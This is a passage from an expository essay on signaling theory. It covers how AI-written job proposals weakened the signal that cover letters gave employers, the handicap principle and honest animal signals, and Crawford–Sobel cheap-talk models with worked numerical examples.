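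Applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average, but this mattered because careful applicants were willing to spend that time on a particular job and others were not. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, which helps explain why they would value even a rough indication of quality.

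After ChatGPT was released, the premium employers paid for well-tailored proposals fell sharply, and these proposals no longer distinguished freelancers who would finish the job from those who would not. In April 2023 the website added its own tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button without telling the employer. Among proposals written with this tool, those that scored higher had taken less time on average.

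This is good evidence that the effort of writing proposals had made them informative, though ChatGPT changed other things too. After ChatGPT's release, the average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, and more of them came from people who had never won a job on the site. Freelancers could also use AI to do the coding. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to the data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fall by 5%.

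Able freelancers lose out partly because they tend to charge more and employers can no longer see what the extra money would buy. Cheaper, less able rivals therefore win more of the work. But the combined gain to employers and freelancers falls by only 1%, because nobody spends time on proposals and employers pay less for the weaker workers they hire. Abolishing the signal would have left the average worker better off in Spence's original market, but here the signal also helped match people to jobs, so losing it does slightly more harm than good.

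The 19% and 14% are the model's estimates, not observed changes. They depend on its assumption that able freelancers find it easier to write a good proposal, an assumption it also uses to infer who is able. The fall in the premium and the lost link to successful work do not depend on this assumption, so they are the stronger evidence for the theory.

### What employers used instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared freelancers on the same website who gained access to its writing tool with those who did not. Access led to better-tailored letters and more replies from employers, and the weakest writers improved most. So each freelancer had a reason to use the tool, even though widespread use made letters less informative. Employers responded by giving more weight to freelancers' past work on the site, which AI could not easily improve. Over the six months of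 the study, Cui, Dias and Ye found no effect on wages or on how often employers and freelancers reached an agreement.

This conflicts less with the simulated losses than it appears to, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people, and even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation the share of jobs filled drops by only 1.5%. It is more doubtful that work history can replace the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible on a freelancer's profile, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals used to reveal. If that is right, employers have turned to a signal that is hard to fake but not very informative. Work history would also be useless for judging newcomers, who have none.

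*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improve the letters of weaker applicants most, but in this study that did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued excellent human-written letters more, which helps strong writers only as long as recruiters can recognize their work.

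Bo Cowgill, asked about the forthcoming paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, said that whether AI blurs the difference between applicants depends on the conditions, and that it can sometimes reveal skill more sharply. For example, if the people who are best at a job also get the most out of AI, it could widen the gap between their applications and everyone else's.

### When imitation becomes cheaper than the real thing

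In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) works out when easier writing makes letters uninformative. In the model, strong and weak applicants can write a letter by hand or pay for an AI tool, and the employer sees only the letter. The tool has a membership fee and a price per unit of use, and editing its output also takes some effort. Weak applicants save more effort by using it, so they start using it for less ambitious letters than strong applicants do.

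This example reuses Spence's numbers, with letter quality in place of schooling. Half of the applicants are strong, and each unit of quality costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong one 0.5 when they write by hand. A tool is then introduced for a fee of 0.3. Each unit written with it costs a weak applicant a further 0.25 and a strong one a further 0.2, including the effort of editing. Applicants choose whichever method costs less for the letter they want.

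| Letter quality | Cost to a weak applicant | Cost to a strong applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

Without the AI tool, a letter of quality 1 would separate the types and cost a strong applicant 0.5. With it, weak applicants switch to AI at a quality of 0.4, while strong applicants write by hand up to a quality of 1. Between those two levels, each additional unit of quality costs a weak applicant 0.25 and a strong one 0.5, the reverse of what single crossing requires. An employer therefore has no reason to attribute a slightly better letter to a strong applicant.

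To stand out, a strong applicant would have to go beyond a quality of 4, where the difference in cost finally exceeds what it was at 0.4. That would cost an extra 0.9, to raise the employer's estimate from the average of 1.5 to 2. It isn't worth it, so everyone sends a letter of quality 0.4 and the employer learns nothing. In general, write π for the share of strong applicants and Δ for the gain from passing as strong rather than weak. Once AI has made better letters cheaper for weak applicants than for strong ones writing by hand, Vaccari shows that everyone can end up sending the same letter if

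weak applicant's cost of the shared letter ≤ πΔ

strong applicant's extra cost of standing out ≥ (1 − π)Δ

In the example, these conditions are 0.4 ≤ 0.5 and 0.9 ≥ 0.5. If only 30% of applicants were strong, sending the shared letter would not be worthwhile for some weak applicants. About 64% of weak applicants would still send it, and the employer would get only partial information about who was strong.

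If the tool had no fee but the same costs per unit, both types of applicant would use it from the start, and strong applicants would keep a small advantage at every level of quality. They could then separate themselves from weak ones, but only with a letter of quality 4, which would cost them 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they used to spend. Lower writing costs can therefore leave the employer fully informed and still make strong applicants worse off. Vaccari finds that competition between companies selling the same finished tool drives the fee to zero.

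Employers can also ask for something that AI is less able to help with, such as a supervised work trial. Suppose a trial costs a strong applicant a quarter of what it costs a weak one. If a short trial costs a weak applicant 0.2, about two-thirds of weak applicants would still complete it and send the letter, so an applicant who did both would be strong with probability 60% instead of 50%. If the trial costs a weak applicant 0.6, the trial and the letter together completely separate strong applicants from weak ones. If it costs a weak applicant 1, nobody needs to write more than a basic letter, and strong applicants incur a total cost of only 0.25.

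These figures assume the tool and its price stay the same. A company with a monopoly might respond to longer trials by redesigning its product. Vaccari finds that in some cases it stops selling to strong applicants who want to stand out and starts selling to weak ones who want to blend in, so requiring more testing leaves the employer knowing less. The employer can prevent this only with a trial demanding enough to deter weak applicants by itself.

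## Whether animal signals are honest because they are costly

A peahen choosing a mate has much the same problem as an employer reading cover letters. She cannot see how healthy a peacock is, and every peacock gains by seeming healthy, but she can see his tail. Charles Darwin assumed that females like long tails and bright colors, and that the extra matings make up for the danger these ornaments bring, but he could not explain why females have such tastes. In 1930 Ronald Fisher suggested that a taste for ornaments might start because healthier males have slightly bigger ones, and then reinforce itself. Once most females like long tails, a female with a long-tailed mate has attractive sons, even if tail length is no longer related to health.

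### Zahavi's handicap

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, argued that females prefer males with long, bright plumes because the plumes are dangerous. They attract predators and make escape harder, so a peacock that survives with them has passed a test that a plain male has not. Zahavi called the ornament a *handicap*. A female would do better with an equally good male who had no plumes, but she cannot identify him, so she accepts the handicap in return for being sure of her mate's quality. Zahavi saw the same pattern in warblers that sing in the open and in kittiwakes, gulls that fight fiercely for nest sites at the center of a colony while safe sites stand empty. He offered these cases as illustrations, not proof. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó 2019) reviews later writings in which Zahavi argued that waste itself makes a signal reliable, because only an animal with plenty to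 spare can squander some of it.

A small example shows the appeal of the 1975 idea and the trouble with it. Suppose equal numbers of good and poor males hatch. Without plumes, 90% of the good males and 60% of the poor ones survive to breed. With plumes, 60% and 15% do. Good males then make up 60% of the plain survivors and 80% of the plumed ones, so a female who chooses plumes gets a better mate on average.

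But the biologist John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that her sons may inherit the plumes too. If sons inherit both the plumes and the quality, 51% of hers will survive, compared with 78% of the sons of a female who chose a plain male. Daughters who inherit the quality without the plumes do better, but their survival rises only from 78% to 84%, which does not make up for the loss of sons. Several mathematical models of the 1970s likewise went against Zahavi. Richard Dawkins added that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favor males with one leg and one eye.

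Zahavi (1977) replied in *The Cost of Honesty* that the models had left out an important point, that animals can adjust their handicaps to their condition. Weak and young deer, for example, grow small antlers or none. If each animal makes this adjustment, and a handicap of a given size costs a strong animal less than a weak one, then honest advertising need not cost much. In the mechanism Zahavi proposed in 1975, the handicap killed off poor males that carried it, whereas in the 1977 version poor males did not grow it because it would have cost them too much.

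### Grafen's model

The 1977 version persuaded most biologists after Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, put it into mathematical form. Each male has a quality *q* that females cannot see. He chooses a level of advertising *a*, and females who observe it form an estimate *p* of his quality. His fitness, roughly the number of offspring he can expect, is *w*(*a*, *p*, *q*). Write *w*₁ for the effect on fitness of a little more advertising, and *w*₂ for the effect of a slightly higher estimate. Grafen's conditions are

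*w*₁ < 0 (advertising is costly)

*w*₂ > 0 (a better reputation helps)

*w*₁/*w*₂ rises with *q*

The ratio is negative, so it rises by getting closer to zero, which means that a better male gives up less for each improvement in his reputation. This is the single-crossing condition from Spence's job market model in different notation. Under these and some technical conditions, there is an equilibrium in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. Grafen also proved a converse, that if males gain from a better reputation and better males advertise more in equilibrium, then the signals must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males. He concluded that Zahavi had been right and that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

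Grafen's own example uses the formula *w* = *p*ʳ*q*ᵃ. The minimum level of advertising is 1, at which a male of quality 0.8 has an 80% chance of surviving. More advertising lowers that chance, to 64% at a level of 2. Males that survive get mates in proportion to *p*ʳ, where a larger *r* means choosier females. If *r* is 3 and the worst male has a quality of 0.2, the equilibrium level is

*a* = 1 − 3 ln(ln *q* ÷ ln 0.2)

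which comes to 1 for the worst male, 3.5 for a male of quality 0.5 and 6.9 for one of quality 0.8. The table gives the fitness of each if he advertises honestly or copies one of the others, with the honest worst male set at 1.

| True quality | Advertises like a 0.2 | Advertises like a 0.5 | Advertises like a 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 36 | 68 |

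Each male does best by being honest, but advertising cuts the best male's chance of survival from 80% to 21%, and the middling male's from 50% to 9%. The size of the reduction also depends on the quality of the worst male, because each male has to advertise more than the male just below him in quality. If the worst male had a quality of 0.01, the male of quality 0.8 would advertise at a level of about 10, and his chance of survival would fall to 11%.

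Penn and Számadó think that Grafen misread his own model and that it does not vindicate Zahavi. No male in the table gains from the danger as such. Each one advertises up to the point where advertising more would do him more harm than good, as with any trait that has both costs and benefits. The cost he would bear at 6.9 deters the middling male from advertising at that level, and the cost he already bears at 3.5 plays no part. Grafen spoke of handicaps because a signal that was free, or equally costly for everyone, would not have worked in his model.

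Both descriptions are consistent with the same calculations. If females could see quality directly, the best male could stop advertising and would survive almost four times as often, so his advertising is a real loss, much like the able worker's schooling. But the model doesn't reward waste. The substantive disagreement is over whether honest animals must lose anything by signaling.

### The price of begging

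Maynard Smith explored this in a game he named after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century English statesman. Sidney, wounded in battle, gave his water to another soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". In the game, the receiver has the water and the sender may beg for it, but the receiver does not know how badly the sender needs it.

Suppose the sender and receiver are siblings, and whoever drinks the water is sure to survive. Without it, the receiver survives with probability 0.8, a healthy sender with probability 0.7, and a needy sender with probability 0.2. Because siblings share half their genes, each one's payoff is its own probability of survival plus half the other's, a total biologists call *inclusive fitness*.

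For the receiver, giving the water away costs 0.2. It is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, if the sender is needy, and half of 0.3, or 0.15, if the sender is healthy. So the receiver wants to give it only to a needy sender. A healthy sender would gain 0.3 from the water and lose half of the receiver's 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. The needy one's net gain is 0.7. If begging costs between 0.2 and 0.7, only the needy beg. In general, let *a* and *b* be what the water adds to the survival of a needy and a healthy sender, *d* what the receiver loses by giving it up, *k* the relatedness and *c* the cost of begging. Honest begging is then stable if

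*a* > *c* + *kd* > *b*

*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*

The minimum signal cost that deters healthy animals from signaling need is *b* − *kd*, which equals what they would gain by lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, point out that this cost does not depend on how common need is, although the value of the information does.

Honest signaling can therefore leave both sender and receiver worse off than no signaling. If half of all senders are needy, a receiver who cannot tell which ones are will give the water to everyone. The sender's inclusive fitness is then 1.4 and the receiver's is 1.3. With honest begging at a cost of 0.2, these fall to 1.2 and 1.275. If only one sender in ten is needy, the receiver will keep the water unless the sender begs, and both gain from the begging.

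Suppose begging costs only 0.1, and 10 of the senders in 100 pairs are needy. If begging always worked, all the healthy senders would beg too, and receivers would stop responding. In the partly separating equilibrium, all 10 needy senders and 40 of the 90 healthy ones beg. A beggar is then needy with probability one fifth, which leaves receivers indifferent between giving the water and keeping it, and they give it half the time. The water is worth 0.2 to a healthy sender, so the expected gain from begging equals the cost of 0.1. Halving the cost of the signal from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the total cost of begging from 2 to 5, because 50 senders beg instead of 10.

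Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger described partly honest equilibria of this kind in 2013, as a middle ground between cheap and costly signals. Grafen had stopped expecting perfect honesty by 1993, when he and Johnstone concluded in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that real signals will almost never achieve it.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

Maynard Smith's game also has honest signals that are free. Suppose a healthy sender has a 95% chance of surviving without the water. It would gain 0.05 by drinking and lose 0.1 through its sibling, so it has no reason to beg. In an interview with Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that he had not thought of this until he worked through the model, and that in such cases the two sides have no conflict of interest.

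Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, showed that an honest signal can be free even if the sender and receiver have a conflict of interest. As in Spence's job market, honesty is stable if the signal costs the low type more than the better response is worth, and the high type less. The high type's cost can therefore be zero or even negative. In Hurd's example, long tail feathers help a good flier catch insects, while a poor flier is better off putting its resources elsewhere. Honest signals can also be free in the begging game. Suppose begging is free, but a receiver that later discovers a beggar was healthy imposes a penalty of 0.25 on it. A healthy sender would lose more than the 0.2 it could gain by lying, so only the needy beg and the penalty is never imposed.

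Hurd doubted that cost-free honest signals would occur where quality and signals vary continuously, since a sender could then exaggerate very slightly. In 2001 Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom answered that honest signals can have arbitrarily low cost if the cost rises steeply just beyond the honest level. *Honest signalling made simple* (Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2023) explains this result.

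Barn swallows illustrate how. Their tail streamers have a best length for flying, which is greater for better birds, and a streamer that is too short or too long is a burden. Say that each unit of apparent quality is worth 1 to a bird, that the best length in suitable units equals its quality, and that a tail *x* units away from that length costs *sx*²/2, where *s* measures how steeply the cost rises. In equilibrium, all but the poorest birds have tails about 1/*s* too long, at a cost of about 1/(2*s*). With *s* at 10, that cost is 0.05, and a bird that wanted to pass for one unit better would pay about 6. With *s* at 100, the two figures are 0.005 and 51. Honesty gets cheaper as lying gets more expensive. (Real streamers are in fact longer than the best length for flight.)

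Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalized the point. They split a sender's fitness into the benefit *B* of the response it asks for and everything else that the signal does to it, *T*:

fitness = *B* + *T*

Honesty is stable only if a sender does best by asking for exactly what the receiver would want to give it. Near that point, *T* must fall as fast as *B* rises, and the total must curve downward on both sides. These conditions fix the slope of *T* and restrict its curvature, but they do not fix its level, which is the cost that an honest sender actually bears. That cost can be positive, zero or negative, because giving all senders of a given quality a bonus of 5, whatever they signaled, would not change their best signal. Számadó and colleagues found such equilibria in Grafen's model too, and in a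 well-known model of chicks begging from their parents.

A "free" honest signal may cost nothing compared with some fixed baseline and still cost more than a weaker signal. If costs change smoothly, an honest sender could always reduce its cost a little by signaling slightly less, as the swallow with its slightly overlong tail could. Chisausky and colleagues note that this last bit of cost disappears only if the cost curve has a sharp kink at the honest level. The remaining cost does not support the handicap principle, because it can be trivial and is not what deters lying.

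### What is left of the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon Zahavi's handicap principle. They find his argument circular, since he explains costly signals by their reliability and reliable signals by their cost. When critics objected that natural selection does not favor waste, Zahavi proposed a separate process, "signal selection", that favors it, but he did not explain how this process works. Penn and Számadó also argue that the evidence is missing. Many honest signals are costly, but this does not mean that the cost keeps them honest, and nobody has worked out how to measure the extra cost that is supposed to guarantee honesty.

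Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose *signaling trade-off theory* as a replacement for costly signaling theory. A trade-off is a gain in one function at the expense of another, such as more matings for a shorter life. In their theory, signals are honest if the trade-off differs between types of signaler so that each type has a different best signal. If the trade-off is the same for all types, nothing prevents imitation, so the theory is meant to cover deception too. A summary from one author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, gives the example of animals that display more when they are close to death, because they have little future left to protect and so lose less by exaggerating.

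This is a convincing correction to Zahavi, but the new theory risks being true by definition, because honest signaling can only be an equilibrium if signalers do not gain by lying. Hurd made a similar remark about his own result in 1995, calling it hardly surprising. Researchers can't predict anything about a particular species without finding out its trade-offs.

Chisausky and colleagues defend costly signaling but agree that the handicap *principle*, the claim that all honest signals under a conflict of interest must be costly, is false. They keep the handicap *hypothesis*, the claim that some signals are honest because they are more costly for worse senders, and that these signals also have a substantial cost for honest senders. In their view, how costly honesty is varies by degree, from substantial to almost nothing, depending on the shape of the cost curve.

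They also correct several critics' claim that better senders must get more benefit for each unit of cost. Suppose two chicks can beg briefly or at length. The hungry one is weak, so begging is harder for it.

| | Brief begging: benefit, cost | Long begging: benefit, cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed chick | 3, 1 | 3.5, 2 | brief |
| Hungry chick | 4, 3 | 6, 4.5 | long |

The begging is honest even though the well-fed chick gets more for its effort at either length. Going from brief to long begging raises the hungry chick's benefit by 2 and its cost by 1.5, so it gains by begging longer. The same change raises the well-fed chick's benefit by only 0.5 and its cost by 1, so it does better to beg briefly. Honesty depends on these added benefits and costs, and the average return can be misleading.

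The two camps agree on most of the mathematics. They disagree about whether "costly signaling" is still a sensible name for it and about how many real signals are costly for honest senders, a question only measurement can settle.

### Signals that cannot be faked

Some signals need no deterrent against faking. Biologists call a signal an *index* if an individual without the relevant quality cannot give it (Fraser 2012, *Costly signalling theories*). For example, a spider that shakes its web reveals its weight to a rival, because a light spider cannot shake the web as hard as a heavy one. Spence used the same word for traits that an applicant cannot change, such as age.

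True indices are probably rarer than they seem. A red deer's deep roar seems to be an index of fighting ability, because a deep roar requires a long neck and big deer have long necks. But stags could evolve longer necks without becoming better fighters. Chisausky and colleagues think the longer necks would harm the stags in other ways by more than the deeper roar would help them. In that case the roar is honest because faking it is too costly, even though honest stags bear no extra cost. In the researchers' view, a true index has to display the quality itself, so an intricate dance can be an index of agility but not of skill at finding food.

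We can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if lying became more rewarding. An index would stay honest, but a signal that is merely costly to fake would stop being reliable once the reward exceeded the cost. In the begging game, a cost of 0.2 is just enough to keep healthy senders quiet. If the water improved their survival by 0.35 instead of 0.3, a lie would be worth 0.25, which is more than the cost, and they would start to beg.

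### Making animals and people lie

The games show that costs can keep signals honest in theory, but *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* points out that this does not mean they do so in nature. Comparing animals in the wild does little to settle this, because in Grafen's equilibrium the males with the largest ornaments also have the highest fitness, having been better to begin with. So a biologist who found that long-tailed birds have more offspring could not conclude that long tails are harmless.

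Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the signal without changing the animal's quality. In 1982 Malte Andersson altered the tail lengths of male widowbirds, and males with lengthened tails attracted more females. Számadó, Zachar and Penn count this as evidence against handicaps, because it shows that a long tail is a good investment. The result does count against pure waste, but it does not distinguish Grafen's model from theirs, because his males also gain more than they lose by advertising.

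Paper wasps provide a better test. Wasps with more broken-up dark marks on their faces tend to fight better. The marks probably take very few resources to grow, so on Zahavi's view any weak wasp could have them and they should be worthless as signals. Elizabeth Tibbetts and her colleagues studied wasps whose marks did not match their ability, including some whose faces they had altered. Chisausky and colleagues report that weak wasps with the marks of a strong fighter suffered much more aggression from other wasps. An honest wasp avoids this extra aggression, as in the begging game with a penalty for liars. The experiments do not show why other wasps benefit from attacking a cheat, since fighting is risky for them too.

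In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens had pairs of blue jays play a signaling game in the laboratory and concluded that costly signals enforce honesty. In a later article, *Why are signals reliable?* (2015), they made the more guarded claim that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances. Making a signal more costly for every sender also makes lying more costly, so a rise in honesty would fit either side of the dispute.

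To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the cost to honest senders independently of what liars would lose. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* did this with human players. It tested whether a cost to honest high-quality senders was enough to make communication reliable. It also compared games with no trade-offs, games with the same trade-off for both types of sender, and games where the trade-off depended on the sender's quality. Changing the trade-offs affected reliability far more than changing the cost to honest senders. The experiment tested humans rather than other animals, but it is the most direct comparison of the two explanations, and it favors the critics.

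Whether a signal can be trusted depends on what a worse sender would lose by giving it. An honest sender may spend a lot, a little or nothing on the signal without affecting its reliability, which is why decades of measuring the energy that animals spend on displays settled so little. In a fully honest equilibrium no sender signals falsely, so the loss never occurs. Observers have to infer it from the sender's circumstances or, as with the wasps, make an animal signal falsely and see what happens to it.

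## How much free talk can convey when interests differ

Cheap talk carries no penalty of its own for lying, whereas a weak wasp with the face of a strong one gets attacked, and a less able worker who tries to pass for able wastes years at school. Any honesty in cheap talk therefore has to come from how the receiver responds. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a sender can convey through cheap talk when the two sides partly disagree.

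### A biased adviser

An adviser knows how serious a military threat is, as a number *t* between 0 and 1. The president knows only that all values are equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the president chooses a level of spending *y*. If she knew the threat, she would set *y* equal to *t*. The adviser always wants *b* more than that. Each loses the square of the distance from their ideal:

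president's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

adviser's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The number *b* is the adviser's bias, and both of them know its value. They agree that a greater threat calls for more spending, but they disagree about how much to spend.

The adviser can't simply report the number. If the president believed him, he would add *b* and get exactly the spending he wanted. If she subtracted *b* to correct for this, he would add 2*b*. But a vaguer report can survive. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at *t*₁. On hearing "low", the president knows that the threat is between 0 and *t*₁, and spends the midpoint, *t*₁/2. On hearing "high", she spends (1 + *t*₁)/2. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, an adviser who sees a threat of exactly *t*₁ must be indifferent between the two words, so his ideal has to lie halfway between the two responses:

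*t*₁ + *b* = ½ [*t*₁/2 + (1 + *t*₁)/2]

which gives *t*₁ = 1/2 − 2*b*. With no bias, the line is in the middle. With a bias of 0.05, it is at 0.4.

Dean's lecture slides extend the argument to any number of messages. At each boundary *t*ᵢ, the adviser must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the one for the interval above:

*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

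This rearranges to

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, together they must fill the range from 0 to 1:

*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* has to be positive, *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the next two are each 0.2 longer than the one before. "Low" therefore means a threat below 0.13, "medium" means one between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" means one above 0.47. The president spends 0.07 after "low", 0.30 after "medium" and 0.73 after "high".

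An adviser who sees a threat of 0.12 would like spending of 0.17. "Low" gives him 0.10 too little and "medium" gives him 0.13 too much, so he says "low". He is honest, even though nobody would punish him for exaggerating, because the smallest exaggeration available to him would raise spending further than he wants.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Share of the president's expected loss that talk removes |
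|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The last column compares the president's average loss with what she would lose by always spending 0.5. A small bias does little harm, even though it rules out exact reports. At a bias of 0.25, the formula puts the cutoff between "low" and "high" at zero, so "low" never applies and the president learns nothing.

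The adviser suffers from his bias too. His expected loss always exceeds the president's by *b*², so before he learns the threat, he too prefers the equilibrium with the most messages. He would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth, but a promise to do so would also be cheap talk.

Sobel and Crawford prove that all equilibria divide the range into intervals like this, for a broad class of preferences and for states that are not equally likely. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

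### Warnings from a firm that would rather seem safe

The adviser's messages differ in precision. "Low", which goes against his bias, places the threat within a range 0.13 wide, while "high" places it within a range 0.53 wide. If "high" were more precise, advisers who saw a middling threat would use it too.

A firm that wants its product to be thought safe has the opposite bias. Let *t* be the danger of the product and *y* the strictness of regulation, and suppose the firm always wants regulation to be 0.05 looser than the government does. The intervals are the same as before, but in reverse order. "Safe" covers everything up to 0.53, "some danger" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "very dangerous" covers the rest. If the firm says "very dangerous", the government sets regulation at 0.93 and is never wrong by more than 0.07. If the firm says "safe", the government learns only that the danger is in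 roughly the lower half of the range.

As the bias grows, warnings become more precise but rarer. At a bias of 0.2, only firms with a danger above 0.9 give a warning. All the others call themselves safe, so the government learns a great deal from a warning but almost nothing from a claim of safety. At 0.25, the warnings stop. A firm with the worst possible evidence would like regulation of 0.75, which is halfway between the 1 it would get by admitting the danger and the 0.5 it would get by appearing average, so it is indifferent between the two. With any larger bias, it would prefer the 0.5.

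All this depends on the government knowing the direction of the firm's bias. If the firm gains from alarm, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more, its bias is like the adviser's, and "very dangerous" covers everything from 0.47 up. The same words mean different things from the two kinds of firm, and an official who can't tell which kind is speaking can't treat a warning as an admission against interest. Critics of the AI companies' warnings in 2026 were in effect disputing the direction of the bias.

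### Why ignored talk is hard to rule out

As in any cheap-talk game, there is also an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the president spends 0.5 whatever he says. An unexpected message does not break this equilibrium, because she can treat it like any other. In Spence's market, by contrast, an employer who paid unschooled workers the graduate wage would give everyone a reason to skip school. The adviser has no similar reason to change what he says, because no message is easier to send than another.

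The tests that narrowed down Spence's equilibria do not help with cheap talk. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, explain that the intuitive criterion applies to signals that nobody sends. With cheap talk, any equilibrium outcome can also arise in an equilibrium where the sender uses every message, so the criterion cannot rule any of them out.

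The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a test for equilibria that relies on the sender and receiver sharing a language. The sender can always say something new, and the receiver will understand it even if she doubts it. Farrell called such a message a *neologism*. It claims that the sender belongs to some set of types, and it is credible if being believed would make the types in that set, and no others, better off than they are in the equilibrium. An equilibrium fails the test if a credible neologism exists.

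For example, suppose an applicant is equally likely to be a specialist or a generalist. The employer can offer a specialist job, a general job or a mixed one. The right job is worth 3 to both sides, the wrong job 0 and the mixed job 2. An employer who ignores what applicants say offers everyone the mixed job. If a specialist says "I am a specialist" and the employer believes it, the specialist gets 3 instead of 2, while a generalist who said the same would get 0. The claim is credible, so the equilibrium in which the employer ignores applicants rightly fails.

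But the test can also reject too much. Suppose generalists get 2 from the mixed job, 1 from the specialist job and −1 from the general job. A generalist would rather be taken for a specialist than be recognized as a generalist, so the types cannot separate, and in the only equilibrium everyone gets the mixed job. Yet "I am a specialist" is still a credible neologism, because a specialist would gain from being believed and a generalist would drop from 2 to 1. The test therefore rejects the only equilibrium. But once the employer believes the claim, applicants who don't make it are taken for generalists, so generalists start to make it too. Critics of the intuitive criterion made the same objection.

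The same thing happens to the adviser with a bias of 0.05. In the equilibrium with three messages, he could say "the threat is above 0.76". If the president believed him, she would spend 0.88 instead of 0.73, which he would prefer exactly when the threat is above 0.76. Blume, Lai and Lim note that whenever Sobel and Crawford's model has an equilibrium in which talk has influence, Farrell's test rejects all of the model's equilibria.

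Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed a milder rule, which rejects an equilibrium only if the type at the bottom of the range would rather identify itself. An adviser who sees no threat wants spending of 0.05. If he could prove his type, he would get 0, which is closer to his ideal than the 0.5 he gets when the president ignores him or the 0.2 he gets with two messages. With three messages he gets 0.07, which is closer still, so he has no wish to identify himself. The rule therefore selects the most informative equilibrium in this example, and it also does so under fairly general conditions.

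In an experiment by Andreas Blume and three colleagues, six senders and six receivers played a game with a conflict like the one between specialists and generalists. In the last five of 40 rounds, the type that wanted to be identified always got its favorite response, which cannot happen in any equilibrium. The other type often imitated it, but not often enough to make receivers stop listening. Farrell's test predicts no outcome for such a game, but the results justified his doubt about the equilibrium.

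An unreliable channel can sometimes help. Suppose the specialist sends the employer a letter, the generalist sends nothing, and half of all letters get lost. An employer who receives no letter thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the applicant is a generalist. At those odds, the general job and the mixed job are equally attractive to the employer, who can therefore offer the mixed one. The generalist has no need to lie, because silence no longer proves that the applicant is a generalist. The specialist gets the specialist job half the time, and both sides do better on average than with a perfect channel.

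### Reputation over repeated advice

Advisers who expect to be consulted again have a reason to stay credible. Sobel analyzed this in 1985 with an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy. The friend always tells the truth, while the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A record of true reports is therefore evidence that the adviser is a friend only to the extent that an enemy would have been likely to lie by now. Suppose the adviser is at first equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy would lie in 40% of cases. After three true reports, the adviser is a friend with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³), or 82%. If the reports concerned small matters on which an enemy would lie only 5% of the time, the probability is 54%, so the receiver has little more reason than before to trust the adviser when a lie would bring a large gain.

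In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asked what happens if an honest adviser also cares about her reputation. In one example, an adviser counsels an investor on a risky asset. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants, while a biased one wants to sell as much of the asset as possible. Suppose half of all advisers are honest, the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time. The investor invests a share of the budget equal to the probability that the asset will do well.

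If there is only one decision, an honest adviser reports her evidence and a biased one always says "buy". Only an honest adviser ever says "don't buy", so the investor invests 10% on hearing it. Either adviser might say "buy", so the investor then invests 63%, instead of the 90% they would invest if they knew the adviser was honest.

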